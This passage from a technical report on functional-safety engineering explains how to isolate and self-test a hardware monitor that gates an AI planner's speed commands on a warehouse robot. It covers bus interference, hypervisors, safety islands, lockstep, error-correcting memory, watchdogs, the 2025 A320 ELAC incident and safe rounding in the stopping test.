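A correctly configured checker stops the runaway transfer from reaching the distance table, but the transfer can still congest the path to the memory. On many chips this path follows AXI4, a standard for on-chip connections. When several parts need the same memory, the interconnect usually serves them in turn, one transfer each. A core often requests only a few words, while an accelerator may request 256, so the core has to wait for 256 words before each of its own short transfers.

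Benz and colleagues had a core copy one kilobyte of data while an accelerator sent 256-word bursts. Each of the core's accesses took 266 cycles instead of 11, and the core ran at 1% of its normal speed. Their AXI-REALM circuits then split the bursts into single words, which raised the core to 68% of its normal speed. The circuits can also give each device a data budget per period and disconnect a device that has used up its budget. Budgets that favoured the core raised it to 95% but left less bandwidth for the accelerator. The circuits took up less than 2% of the chip and added one cycle of delay.

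Splitting bursts was less effective when the data came from external memory through a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The accelerator's data displaced the core's data in the cache. When the accelerator moved 64 kilobytes, the core reached only 23% of its normal speed.

Garofalo, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *A Reliable, Time-Predictable Heterogeneous SoC for AI-Enhanced Mixed-Criticality Edge Applications*, added cache partitioning and measured its effect on Carfield, a research chip. A time-critical task took 225 times as long while a DMA engine was reading from the same external memory. Regulating the traffic reduced the slowdown to about 5 times, and reserving more than half of the cache for the task reduced it further, to about 1.3 times.

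In another test, two accelerators shared the on-chip memory, and the critical one became 12 times slower. Regulating memory access restored 95% of its speed but slowed the other accelerator. When the two used separate parts of the memory through separate connections, both ran at full speed. It is therefore better to give the monitor its own memory, where its data fit, than to regulate access to a shared one.

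Many of the same researchers worked on both studies and tested their own circuits. The slowdowns were also measured in particular benchmarks, and a different pattern of transfers could cause a larger slowdown.

The robot's reaction budget allows 20 milliseconds for the monitor and has another 49 to spare. With a 225-fold slowdown, any monitor that normally takes more than 0.3 milliseconds would exceed the combined 69 milliseconds and finish too late. The robot's monitor normally takes far less than 0.3 milliseconds because it only looks up a distance in a short table, so overwritten data are a greater danger to it than the slowdown. A reachability check would be more vulnerable to the slowdown, which would increase the 2 milliseconds that Mehmood and colleagues measured to 450.

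The AXI-REALM circuits are inactive after a reset until a trusted core configures them. If the chip resets while the robot is moving, the gate must keep the brakes on until that core has finished.

### Devices that stop answering

A device can also block the interconnect by failing to reply to a request. AXI4 sets no deadline for a reply (Liang, Benz and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable AXI4 Transaction Monitoring for Mixed-Criticality SoCs*), so the interconnect can't distinguish a slow device from one that has stalled. If the monitor requests the wheel speed from a stalled device, the monitor may wait forever, and the unanswered request can block other traffic until the whole chip restarts.

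Liang and colleagues developed a time-out unit that sits between the interconnect and one device. It counts the cycles while a reply is outstanding. If the count exceeds a limit, the unit blocks new requests to the device and answers all pending ones with error messages, so that the rest of the chip can continue. It can also trigger a reset of the device. They built three versions:

| What the unit times | Area in gates | Median detection time | Calculated worst case |
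|---|---|---|---|
| Each phase of a transfer | 40,600 | 191 cycles | 349 cycles |
| Each channel | 25,700 | 213 cycles | 375 cycles |
| Whole transfers | 4,400 | 712 cycles | 962 cycles |

At 1 GHz, all of these times are under a microsecond. Answering the pending requests can take longer. The units in the table can track 64 reads at once, and if each were 256 words long, the two larger versions would need up to 16,384 cycles, or about 16 microseconds. This is still about a thousandth of the time available to the robot's monitor, so the smallest version is fast enough, and the larger ones mainly help engineers find out what failed.

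The worst cases apply to 32-word transfers and a memory with a fixed response time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit must be chosen statistically for memories whose response time varies widely, such as those with an LPDDR controller. If the limit is too short, the unit will cut off a working device.

They also simulated 1.2 million faults and report that the units detected every one that violated the AXI4 protocol or stalled a transfer. Most faults that had an effect did neither. Depending on where the researchers injected the faults, the most detailed version detected only 18% to 36% of those that had an effect. The rest mainly corrupted data in transfers that looked normal, which a time-out can't detect if the data, such as an incorrect wheel speed, arrives on time.

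### Clock, power and heat

A timer counts clock cycles, so it can't detect that its own clock is slow. The robot's monitor brakes if a scanner sweep is more than 49 milliseconds overdue. If a fault halved the shared clock's frequency, the timer would wait 98 milliseconds. That extra delay alone would use up another 0.18 metres, and the robot could touch the person at about 0.2 m/s. Comparing two cores on the same clock would not reveal the fault because both would be equally slow. The monitor therefore needs its own oscillator, or a watchdog that has one.

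An accelerator that suddenly starts computing draws a surge of current, which can briefly lower the voltage and corrupt the monitor's memory. A shared regulator that fails with too high a voltage can destroy both processors. Separate regulators prevent the first problem, and each also needs a circuit that disconnects its output if the voltage is wrong. The two regulators can share the robot's battery, since a complete loss of power releases the spring-applied brakes and stops the robot. A car that must keep steering also needs a second battery.

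Heat is harder to block. On a single chip, the monitor gets almost as hot as the accelerator beside it, so the designer can only add a temperature sensor and a circuit that switches the accelerator off before the monitor exceeds its temperature limit. On separate chips, distance and separate cooling give the monitor more time before it overheats.

### Keeping the actuator gate out of reach

The Simplex proof applies to the robot only if every route from the planner to the motors passes through the gate. *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning* (Biondi, Nesti and colleagues) therefore connects the actuators only to the critical part of the system.

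A shared network is the most obvious way for commands to bypass the gate. On a CAN bus, which many vehicles and machines use, any connected computer can send a drive command. A faulty computer that constantly sends high-priority messages can also block a stop command. The motor drives therefore need a network that only the gate can access, and the brakes need a separate wire.

Other ways to disable the gate are easier to overlook. If the gate is an output pin on the main chip, configuration registers determine which circuit controls the pin and whether that circuit receives a clock signal. Software that can write to these registers can disable the gate without sending it a command. Debug connectors, reset lines and firmware updates can have the same effect.

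The gate must also pass on exactly the command that the monitor checked. Suppose the planner writes a request for 0.5 m/s to shared memory and the monitor approves it. If a runaway memory transfer then changes the value to 2.0 m/s before the gate reads it, the robot executes an unchecked command. To prevent this, the monitor can copy the request into private memory, check the copy and send that same copy to the gate. Each approval should also expire, and the gate should apply the brakes if the next one is overdue. Otherwise, the robot could keep executing the last command after the monitor freezes.

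Biondi and colleagues connect high-performance sensors only to the non-critical part, because drivers for these sensors usually exist only for large operating systems such as Linux. They connect simpler sensors to both parts. The robot's protective scanner has to connect directly to the enforcement side, because the planner's computer could otherwise delay or change the distances the monitor relies on.

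### A hypervisor on one chip

The designer can provide this protection on a single chip with a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems and gives each its own memory, cores and devices. Nesti and colleagues used one called CLARE for their pendulum. The network runs on Linux in one partition, and the monitor runs in another, which also connects to the sensors and the motor. CLARE also partitions the cache, reserves memory bandwidth, and can shut down a partition that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted backup.

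Nesti and colleagues chose this arrangement because many machines have no space, weight or power to spare for a second computer. In the similar design by Biondi and colleagues, the hypervisor and the critical partition are the only software that has to be certified. Linux may crash or come under an attacker's control.

If a transfer by the accelerator runs past the end of the planner's partition, an I/O memory management unit (IOMMU) should block it. This works only if the hypervisor has configured the IOMMU correctly and the accelerator's requests pass through it. Cunha and colleagues warn that these units often cover only some of the devices on a chip. If the accelerator is not covered, the transfer can overwrite the monitor or the hypervisor.

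The designer also has to check which memory accesses the bandwidth reservation covers. A scheme that counts only the processor cores' accesses does not slow down an accelerator, so the accelerator's transfers could delay the monitor even though they can't change its data.

The seL4 kernel can also serve as the separating layer. Nesti and colleagues cite a project that used it to isolate trusted from untrusted software in drones. The mathematical proof of seL4's code makes the hypervisor's correctness easier to defend, but the designer still has to show that the devices cannot bypass the hypervisor. No hypervisor protects the monitor from a failure of the chip's clock or power supply.

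### Safety islands in IGX Thor and Carfield

A safety island gives the monitor its own processor on the same chip. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) lists the usual tasks of such islands as watchdog functions, fault detection, emergency transitions and safety policy enforcement. If the robot's monitor runs entirely from the island's own memory, and a firewall blocks writes from outside, the runaway transfer can neither change the monitor's data nor slow it down. The island is still vulnerable if it reads the scanner's distances from main memory, where the transfer can overwrite them.

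In June 2026, NVIDIA launched a robot safety platform based on IGX Thor, a computer module with 14 main processor cores and an AI accelerator. The company says the module's safety island is SIL 3 capable, has its own input and output, power and clocks, and is physically isolated from the main computer. It also lists firewalls on the chip's internal network, memory protection for devices, and monitors for clocks, voltages and temperature. A hypervisor is available to separate Linux from QNX, a real-time operating system.

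"SIL 3 capable" means that a designer can use the island in a SIL 3 safety function, but whether a robot with an IGX Thor meets SIL 3 also depends on the rest of the chain. NVIDIA describes the safety protocol for its sensor link as SIL 2, so a monitor that relied on this link alone for its distance readings could not meet SIL 3 without further measures.

NVIDIA also advertises more than 22,000 safety mechanisms, but this number does not measure the proportion of faults they detect. The application note on using the module for safety is available only under a confidentiality agreement. An assessor would need that note, particularly the list of what the island still shares with the main computer.

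Carfield is much smaller, but its design is public. It measures 4.09 by 3.93 millimetres, according to *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026), and uses about 1.2 watts. Its safety island has three cores that run in lockstep, with private error-correcting memory. Garofalo and colleagues report that it responds to an interrupt within 6 clock cycles, compared with 12 and 20 for two commercial chips.

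Because the design is public, an assessor can inspect the circuits, including any that cross the island's boundary. For example, Carfield has five processing domains but only three clock domains, so some processing domains must share a clock. A designer would have to check whether the island shares its clock. Carfield is also a research chip, so it lacks the development and testing records needed to certify a commercial product.

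### A separate microcontroller

If the monitor runs on its own microcontroller, the accelerator cannot write to the monitor's memory because that memory is outside its address space. The two chips exchange messages over a cable or a few tracks on the board. At 10 megabits per second, a 16-byte message takes 13 microseconds. This delay is negligible for the robot, but a request and a reply would take 26 microseconds, and the pendulum controller had only 24 left.

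The runaway transfer can still overwrite messages before they leave the main computer. A random value in a correctly formatted message is harmless, because the monitor checks it like any other request from the planner. Malformed messages are more dangerous if the receiving program has a bug, such as copying a message longer than its buffer. Messages should therefore have a fixed length, and the program that receives them belongs to the trusted base.

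A cable also does not guarantee temporal isolation. A main computer that sends continuously over this link can deliver about 78,000 messages per second. If each one interrupts the microcontroller for 10 microseconds, this takes up 78% of its time. The microcontroller can limit this load by reading one message at fixed intervals and discarding the rest.

NVIDIA's platform also includes a separate safety microcontroller, with Infineon, NXP and Texas Instruments as partners for these chips. Hardware error reports go to both this microcontroller and the safety island. The microcontroller can therefore still respond if a fault disables the whole main chip, provided it has its own power and clock and can apply the brakes by itself.

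### An FPGA or a relay

In an FPGA, the designer can build the monitor as a circuit without a processor or an operating system. One part of the circuit receives the planner's messages and another compares the scanner's distances with the table. The two parts work in parallel, so a flood of messages doesn't slow the comparison. The main computer could then interfere with the monitor only through the FPGA's configuration, which determines what its circuits do. If the main computer loads that configuration at start-up, a corrupted file can replace the monitor, so the FPGA should load it from a memory that the main computer can't write to.

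The FPGA also has to be on a separate chip to be fully separated. The AMD chip used by Nesti and colleagues combines processors and an FPGA. A monitor in that FPGA would avoid most software faults but would still share a power supply and heat with the processors.

A hard-wired relay has no memory or software that the runaway transfer could change. Many protective scanners have an output that switches off when an object enters a preset zone, which can cut the brakes' holding current through a relay. A typical relay takes about 10 milliseconds to open, half the time the robot's budget allows for the gate.

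However, a relay cannot calculate a distance from the speed. The designer would have to set a single zone to 3.82 metres to allow for full speed, and the robot could then never move within 3.82 metres of a rack in front of it. A better arrangement uses a microcontroller or an FPGA as the monitor and a relay as the gate.

### Choosing the degree of separation

The delays in the table are rough values, which a designer would replace with guaranteed ones for the actual parts:

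| Separation | Added cost | Added delay | Still shared | What the assessor must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | No extra chip, but less cache and bandwidth for the planner | Microseconds, depending on memory traffic | Memory, interconnect, clock, power, heat | A correct hypervisor and configuration, control of every DMA device, worst-case times under heavy traffic |
| Safety island | A more specialised main chip | About a microsecond | The chip itself, its heat, and sometimes clocks or memory | The chipmaker's safety documents, and proof that the monitor uses only protected resources |
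| Separate microcontroller | A second chip with its own regulator, clock and software | Tens of microseconds | Circuit board, battery, message link | Safe handling of any message, independent power and clock |
| Separate FPGA or relay | A second chip and circuit design, or a relay and wiring | Tens of microseconds for an FPGA, about 10 ms for a relay | Circuit board or housing, battery | The circuit itself, and for an FPGA, protection of its configuration |

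For the warehouse robot, a separate microcontroller with a relay as its gate is probably the best choice. The monitor needs so little computing power that a small microcontroller is enough, and all the added delays fit within the reaction budget. The assessor also has much less to examine, because the behaviour of the accelerator, the cache and the interconnect no longer affects whether the monitor can stop the robot.

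A car is harder to design this way because a monitor that processes lidar data, such as the one in Perception Simplex, needs far more computing power than a small microcontroller has. A safety island may be powerful enough, or the designer can give the monitor a second large computer. Either way, a separate microcontroller can control the gate and activate the fallback when the monitor's approvals stop arriving.

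## Detecting faults inside the enforcement hardware

### A fault that nobody notices

If the warehouse robot's main computer breaks down, someone usually notices within minutes, because the robot stops or the monitor keeps braking it. A broken monitor can go unnoticed, because the robot may behave just as it did before.

Suppose the monitor stores the minimum distance for 2.0 m/s as 3,820 millimetres, which is 111011101100 in binary. If the leftmost bit flips from 1 to 0, the entry becomes 1,772. The robot still stops in front of every rack, because it needs only 1.68 metres to do so. But it needs 3.82 metres to stop for a person walking towards it, and it would hit that person at up to 1.7 m/s. The fault stays hidden as long as the planner slows down for people by itself, which makes it a dangerous undetected failure.

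The enforcement hardware therefore has to test itself, and the gate has to apply the brakes when a test fails. A fault that would have disabled the protection then causes only an unnecessary stop.

### Diagnostic coverage and the time available

Diagnostic coverage is the fraction of dangerous hardware failures that the built-in tests detect:

$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}}$$

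Here λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect and λ_DU is the rate of those they miss, so frequent failures count for more than rare ones. The calculation does not include design mistakes. Under ISO 13849, coverage from 60% to below 90% is low, from 90% to below 99% is medium, and 99% or more is high.

A test also has to find the fault in time. ISO 26262 calls the time between a fault and a possible accident the fault-tolerant time interval. For the robot, the worst moment for a fault is just before the monitor commands a stop. The reaction budget then has 169 milliseconds left, and the gate and brakes need 120 of them, so the hardware must detect the fault within 49 milliseconds.

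Some tests can't run that often. For a single channel with its own test equipment, ISO 13849 also allows tests that run at least 100 times as often as the safety function has to act. If the monitor had to intervene once an hour, a test every 36 seconds would be enough. But the required test rate then depends on how often the planner makes the monitor intervene. If a retrained planner needed ten interventions an hour, the test would have to run every 3.6 seconds. Slow tests are therefore best kept for faults that no fast test can find.

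### Lockstep

In lockstep, two cores run the same program on the same inputs, and a circuit compares their outputs in every clock cycle. If the outputs differ, one core has malfunctioned. The circuit cannot identify which one, so the gate applies the brakes. Lockstep detects most core faults within microseconds, although a flipped bit in a register causes no mismatch until the program uses that register.

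The two cores usually share a power supply and a clock, so a brief voltage dip could corrupt the same instruction in both. The comparator would not detect the error because the two wrong results would be identical. Designers therefore run the second core a few cycles behind the first and delay the first core's outputs by the same amount before the comparison. With an offset of two cycles at 200 MHz, the cores are 10 nanoseconds apart. A disturbance then affects them at different points in the program, so their results will probably differ.

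The comparator can fail too. If its output is stuck on "equal", lockstep gives no protection, so a start-up test has to feed the comparator a deliberate mismatch.

Lockstep is available in certified products. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* cites a 2025 announcement by Andes Technology, a processor designer, that its D45-SE processor had achieved ASIL D certification. The processor combines two cores in lockstep with error-correcting memory and protection for its connections. The certificate does not cover the programs customers run on the processor.

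A comparator only establishes that two copies of a program produced the same result from the same input. If the program contains a design mistake, such as the wrong braking deceleration, or the input is wrong, both results are wrong in the same way. For example, when interference on the cable changes a distance of 1.9 metres to 5.9, both cores accept full speed. The time offset between the cores doesn't help, because either error is still there two cycles later.

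A corrupted message is easy to catch if the scanner attaches a checksum and a sequence number to each sweep and the monitor rejects any sweep where they do not match. Finding design errors requires a proof that the design is correct, or a second monitor that other engineers develop from separately written requirements.

### Three cores and a vote

A voter that compares three cores can identify the one that disagrees. The processor can then copy the state of the two healthy cores into the third and restart it while the healthy pair runs in lockstep.

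This matters for fail-operational machines such as aircraft, but the warehouse robot gains little because it can stop. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), who has worked on avionics software for decades, calls such redundancy the main protection against bit flips in aircraft. A third core does not catch the design errors and wrong inputs that two cores miss.

### Error-correcting memory

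Lockstep would also have missed the flipped bit in the distance table if both cores read the table from the same memory. Error-correcting memory stores check bits with each word. Each check bit records whether a particular selection of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When a core reads the word, a circuit recalculates the check bits and identifies the flipped bit from which ones no longer match. The circuit would correct 1,772 back to 3,820 before the monitor used it.

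*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor design for satellites that uses a common error-correcting code, with 7 check bits for every 32 bits of data. The code corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. Three or more flips can look like a single flip elsewhere in the word, and the circuit may then change a bit that was correct.

Single bit flips can accumulate in a memory word that no program reads. *Single Event Upset*, an article by SIDC, the Belgian space-weather centre, quotes an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at cruising altitude during the peak of a solar storm. At that rate, a monitor with 64 kilobytes of memory would have one flip about every 11 days. The rate is far lower on the ground, but a robot may run for years. Tedeschi and colleagues therefore include scrubbers, circuits that periodically read through the memory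 and repair single errors before a second flip occurs in the same word.

A memory fault can also return an intact word from the wrong address, such as the minimum distance for 1.0 m/s, and its check bits will match. Daniels adds that error-correcting memory does not protect the processor's registers and cache.

Software can fill part of this gap. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If a fault sets all three locations to zero, the inverted copy no longer matches the others. The program restored any corrupted copy from the intact ones and recorded how often this happened.

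### Self-tests

At start-up, the monitor can run tests that would be impossible while the robot is moving, such as writing patterns to every memory cell and reading them back, or switching each output on and off. If the robot then runs for 20 hours, a fault that occurs soon after start-up can go undetected by these tests for most of that time.

Periodic tests shorten that time by dividing the work into slices. If the monitor tests one of 500 slices every 20 milliseconds, it completes a full round in 10 seconds. That is still much longer than 49 milliseconds, but the monitor can check the most important data with every slice, since a checksum over the distance table takes only microseconds.

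The monitor can also test its own decision with an invented reading, but some readings would miss a fault. With the corrupted entry of 1.77 metres, the monitor would still correctly reject full speed for a person 1 metre away, so a test with that reading would pass. Testing with 3.81 metres, which the monitor must reject, and 3.83 metres, which it must accept, would reveal the fault. The gate has to ignore the verdicts on these invented readings, and the circuit that makes it do so needs its own test, because a fault there could make the gate ignore real verdicts.

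Self-tests mainly find permanent faults. If a particle corrupts a single calculation, the next test will detect nothing wrong. Aviation guidance that Daniels cites recommends repeating a failed test to confirm the fault, but the robot should brake before the test is repeated because it has no time to wait for the result.

### Windowed watchdogs

An ordinary watchdog reacts only to a missing reset, so it does not detect a program stuck in a short loop containing the reset instruction. A windowed watchdog also reacts to a reset that comes too early.

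Suppose the monitor normally resets the watchdog every 20 milliseconds, and the watchdog accepts a reset between 15 and 25 milliseconds after the last one. If the monitor freezes, the watchdog opens the gate within 25 milliseconds, well under the 49-millisecond limit. A watchdog with its own oscillator also detects a monitor clock running at half speed, because the resets would then be 40 milliseconds apart.

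A clock that is up to 20% slow stays inside the window, so every timer in the monitor could run 25% too long without being detected. The timer for an overdue scanner sweep should therefore be set to 39 milliseconds instead of 49.

Some watchdogs also send the program a number and require an answer that depends on every step it has completed. These watchdogs detect skipped steps but not wrong data.

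### Reading back the gate

The monitor's decision has no effect if the gate is stuck. Relay contacts can weld together, which keeps the relay closed after its coil loses power. Safety relays have a second contact that is mechanically linked to the main one and cannot close while the main one is welded. The monitor can read this second contact to check whether the relay has opened.

With only one relay, the monitor would detect the weld but could not cut the current. The robot therefore needs two relays in series, so that either one can cut the current and let the springs apply the brakes. Whenever the robot parks, the monitor opens the relays one at a time and reads both contacts. If one has welded, the other keeps the robot at a standstill until someone repairs the welded one. Between parking stops, the robot loses its protection only if both relays weld.

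The transistors that supply the relay coils can be tested much faster. The monitor switches each one off for a millisecond and checks whether the voltage falls. The relay takes about 10 milliseconds to open, so it stays closed and the robot keeps moving. Comparing the measured wheel speed with the approved speed also detects a motor drive that ignores the gate.

### Adding up the coverage

The overall coverage depends mostly on the weakest test. The figures below are assumptions for the robot's monitor and gate:

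| Part | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Main test | Share detected | Undetected per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 200 | Lockstep | 99% | 2 |
| Memory | 300 | Error correction and scrubbing | 99% | 3 |
| Clock and power | 100 | Windowed watchdog, voltage monitor | 90% | 10 |
| Gate | 100 | Read-back | 99% | 1 |
| Scanner and speed inputs | 100 | Plausibility check | 60% | 40 |
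| Total | 800 | | 93% | 56 |

The inputs account for an eighth of the dangerous failures but more than two thirds of the 56 that go undetected. Perfect lockstep would detect only 2 of those 56. If a second speed sensor and message checksums raised input coverage to 99%, 17 failures would remain undetected and overall coverage would be 98%. These percentages are only as accurate as the list of failures used to calculate them, and engineers check them by injecting faults.

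### Protecting an AI accelerator

Designers can apply the same methods to the hardware that runs the neural network. Tedeschi and colleagues' Safe-NEureka accelerator has 16 processing elements, divided into two halves. In performance mode, each half works on a different part of the image. In redundancy mode, both halves receive identical inputs and weights, but the second half runs one clock cycle behind the first. A checker compares their outputs before the accelerator writes them to memory. If they differ, the accelerator discards that part of the result and recalculates it.

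Complete duplication would at least double the area, but Safe-NEureka takes up only 15% more than the unprotected accelerator because it uses the two halves already there. The main drawback is lower speed, with throughput falling by 48% in redundancy mode and about 5% in performance mode. The control circuits, which direct all the processing elements, occupy only about a tenth of the accelerator, so Safe-NEureka uses three copies of them and takes a majority vote.

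In a simulation of the accelerator's logic gates with injected faults, redundancy mode reduced faulty executions by 96%. The recalculation corrects errors caused by temporary faults. A permanent fault in one half would produce a mismatch every time, so the accelerator would need a retry limit or a watchdog to end the loop.

Some lower-overhead methods of handling faults rely on a network's tolerance of small errors. One limits the network's internal values to the range seen in earlier runs, because flips in high-order bits cause the worst errors. Another adds checksums to the matrices so that errors in their product can be detected.

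The 96% figure measures how reliably the hardware carries out the network's calculations, but not whether the network's decisions are right. If the network misclassifies a person, both halves calculate the same wrong result and the checker passes it. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* points out that ISO 26262's model of random hardware faults likewise does not cover failures of perception and decision. ISO 21448 covers those.

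The robot's safety guarantee doesn't need a protected accelerator, because it holds whatever the planner outputs. Protecting the accelerator can still reduce needless stops, and it matters more where a network is part of the safety function, as with cameras that permit higher speeds.

### The Airbus A320 event of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after 4 to 5 seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, republished on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025).

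The elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) controls the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. JetBlue's fault report, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reproduces, contains the message "ELAC 2 PITCH FAULT" and identifies that computer as the cause. According to an early notice from the American authorities, published by the French investigation bureau (BEA) in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the movement likely occurred during a switchover between ELACs.

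On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. It told airlines that the vulnerability was in one hardware version, ELAC B, with software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace L104 with the earlier version L103+ before the next flight. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need the change. According to SIDC, fewer than 100 still needed it by 1 December.

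Experts questioned the explanation almost at once. In *Expert comment*, Ryden and Dyer (2025), who study radiation effects at the University of Surrey, found the word "intense" puzzling because radiation on 30 October was normal for that altitude and there was no solar event of concern. SIDC likewise found no burst of solar protons that day and considers a chance hit by a cosmic ray, a high-energy particle from outside the solar system, more plausible. SIDC also reports that Airbus tested several explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all except a bit flip caused by radiation.

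A solar storm arrived on 11 November, before airlines had removed L104. Radiation at cruising altitude briefly rose to almost ten times the normal level, and ESA's *When the Sun disrupts aviation* says that nobody had reported a major effect on aviation. The lack of reports is weak evidence against a bit flip, because a few hours at ten times the normal rate expose the fleet to no more radiation than a day or two of ordinary flying.

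The NTSB has apparently not yet named a cause. Its preliminary report of 29 January 2026 mentions only that Airbus had identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. In May, Daniels described the investigation as ongoing. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, keeps the ban on L104 and permits other approved versions as well as L103+. It still calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation.

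Little is publicly known about the computer's internal monitoring. The aircraft recorded a fault in ELAC 2, so some check responded, but the public record does not show whether it did so before, during or after the movement. According to AeroMorning, Airbus told airlines that the same hardware was not affected when it ran earlier software. If so, the difference lies in the L104 software. No public document explains what L104 changed, which data were corrupted, or why the computer's checks let the elevator move.

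Daniels guesses that L104 added a function whose results the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software lacked protection such as triple copies of critical data. This would fit the evidence, but so would a fault in the switchover itself.

By returning to L103+, Airbus treated the same computer as safe with one program and unsafe with another. Whichever explanation proves correct, diagnostic coverage therefore depends on the software as well as the hardware, and adding a function to the robot's monitor can reduce it even if the hardware stays the same.

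## Proving that the constraint is enforced, down to the circuit

Lockstep cores and error-correcting memory help the monitor's hardware execute its program correctly, but they do not show that the program is right. For that, a reviewer needs an unbroken argument from the physics of braking to the current in the gate's relay coils. For the warehouse robot, the argument consists of five statements:

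| Statement | Method | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| If the robot brakes whenever a command fails the stopping test, it is at rest before it touches a person | Hybrid-systems proof | Brakes, walking speed and delays are as modelled |
| The code or circuit computes that test and rounds only in the safe direction | Proof about the arithmetic, verified compilation, equivalence checking | The reference is right and the chip works as documented |
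| The result is ready in time | Worst-case timing analysis | The processor model is accurate and interference has a limit |
| Every command passes through the gate | Architecture contracts, model checking | The model contains every connection |
| Nothing outside the trusted base can alter the monitor or the gate | Proof of the separating software, or separate hardware | Memory protection works and covers every device |

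A strong proof of one statement does not make up for a gap in another. Most published projects cover only two or three of the five, so the reviewer has to check which ones have not been proved for a "formally verified" monitor.

### From the physics to a test

A hybrid system combines the separate steps of a computer program with continuous motion between the steps. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe such systems in a logic that can express both, and illustrate it with a water tank. A controller measures the water level *x* and sets the flow *f* into or out of the tank. It runs again after ε seconds at the latest. To keep the level below the maximum *m*, it may choose only flows that satisfy

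$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}$$

Until the next run, the level can rise by at most *f*ε, which is no more than the remaining space *m* − *x*. If the tank has room for 0.2 litres and ε is 0.5 seconds, the inflow may be up to 0.4 litres per second. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks this argument for every starting level and any number of cycles.

ModelPlex then derives two run-time tests from the proved model. The controller monitor tests whether the model permits the unverified controller's decision. The plant monitor tests whether the new sensor readings fit the model's physics. If rain made the tank's level rise faster than the flow allows, the plant monitor would detect the mismatch. The tool also proves the tests correct, so nobody has to write them by hand.

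The same method would confirm the robot's stopping inequality. The designer would have to write down the braking deceleration, the walking speed and the longest delay, because the proof fails without them.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) point out in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that many publications on Simplex simply assume a verified backup controller, and that without the verification all of Simplex's guarantees are lost. Their method calculates sets that overestimate which states the system can reach under the backup controller. The proof is complete when a new set lies entirely inside the earlier ones, because the system can then reach no new states. However, the overestimates accumulate, and the sets may grow so much that this never happens.

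Overestimating also makes the proven region too small, so the monitor interrupts the machine needlessly. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these interruptions while the machine runs. When the monitor rejects a command, their software tries to prove that the backup controller could have recovered from the state the command would have led to. If the proof succeeds, the monitor accepts that state from then on. Because this software extends the proven region, it becomes part of the trusted base.

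### Which way to round

ModelPlex produces tests for real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that a computer cannot execute such tests without error. The computer has to round, and rounding in the wrong direction can turn a rejection into an approval.

The robot's test is simple enough to translate by hand. With the reaction time of 0.34 seconds, the robot needs a distance of *v*²/4 + 0.8*v* + 0.34(*v* + 1.6) metres. Let the monitor count the distance *D* in whole millimetres and the speed *V* in whole millimetres per second. After multiplication by 4,000 to remove the fractions, the test is

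$$4000\,D \;\ge\; V^2 + 4560\,V + 2{,}176{,}000$$

This comparison involves no division, so it is exact. At 2.0 m/s the right-hand side is 15,296,000, and *D* must be at least 3,824. The robot's distance table lists 3,820 millimetres, which is 4 millimetres too short because someone rounded it to the nearest centimetre. With that entry, the robot could touch a person at about 5 millimetres per second. Nobody would be hurt, but the robot would violate the constraint and the proof would fail.

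The numbers also have to fit in the processor's registers. Within the scanner's range, the left-hand side reaches 16 million, far below the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion. A 16-bit register holds numbers only up to 65,535, so both sides would overflow and the comparison would be meaningless.

Rounding remains necessary where physical quantities become whole numbers:

| Quantity | Round | Effect of rounding the other way |
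|---|---|---|
| Measured distance | Down | The person seems farther away |
| Measured or requested speed | Up | The stopping distance seems shorter |
| Guaranteed deceleration | Down | The brakes seem stronger |
| Walking speed and reaction time | Up | The gap seems to close more slowly |
| Minimum distance stored in a table | Up | The monitor accepts too small a gap |
| Speed sent to the motors | Down | The robot drives faster than the monitor checked |

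Suppose the monitor worked in centimetres and rounded speed and distance to the nearest whole number. At 1.984 m/s, with a person 3.786 metres away, the robot needs 3.790 metres and must brake. The monitor would round the speed to 1.98 m/s, which requires only 3.781 metres, and the distance to 3.79 metres, so it would accept. If it instead rounded the speed up to 1.99 m/s and the distance down to 3.78 metres, it would require 3.803 metres and brake.

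When the monitor calculates in millimetres, safe rounding makes the robot brake at most about 3 millimetres early. Measurement errors require a much larger margin. If the scanner can be wrong by 30 millimetres and the speed sensor by 20 millimetres per second, the monitor has to allow for both before it compares the measured distance with the required one. At full speed it then requires about 3.90 metres of clear distance, which is still within the scanner's 4.0-metre range.

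If a table has one row for every 0.1 m/s, the monitor must also round speeds between rows up to the next row, which makes the robot brake up to 0.21 metres early. Calculating the formula instead avoids this loss but requires a few multiplications.

The test has only about eight million combinations of speed and distance, so a computer can compare the finished monitor's output with the exact formula's result for every one. This amounts to a proof for this part of the chain.

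### VeriPhy: from the model to machine code

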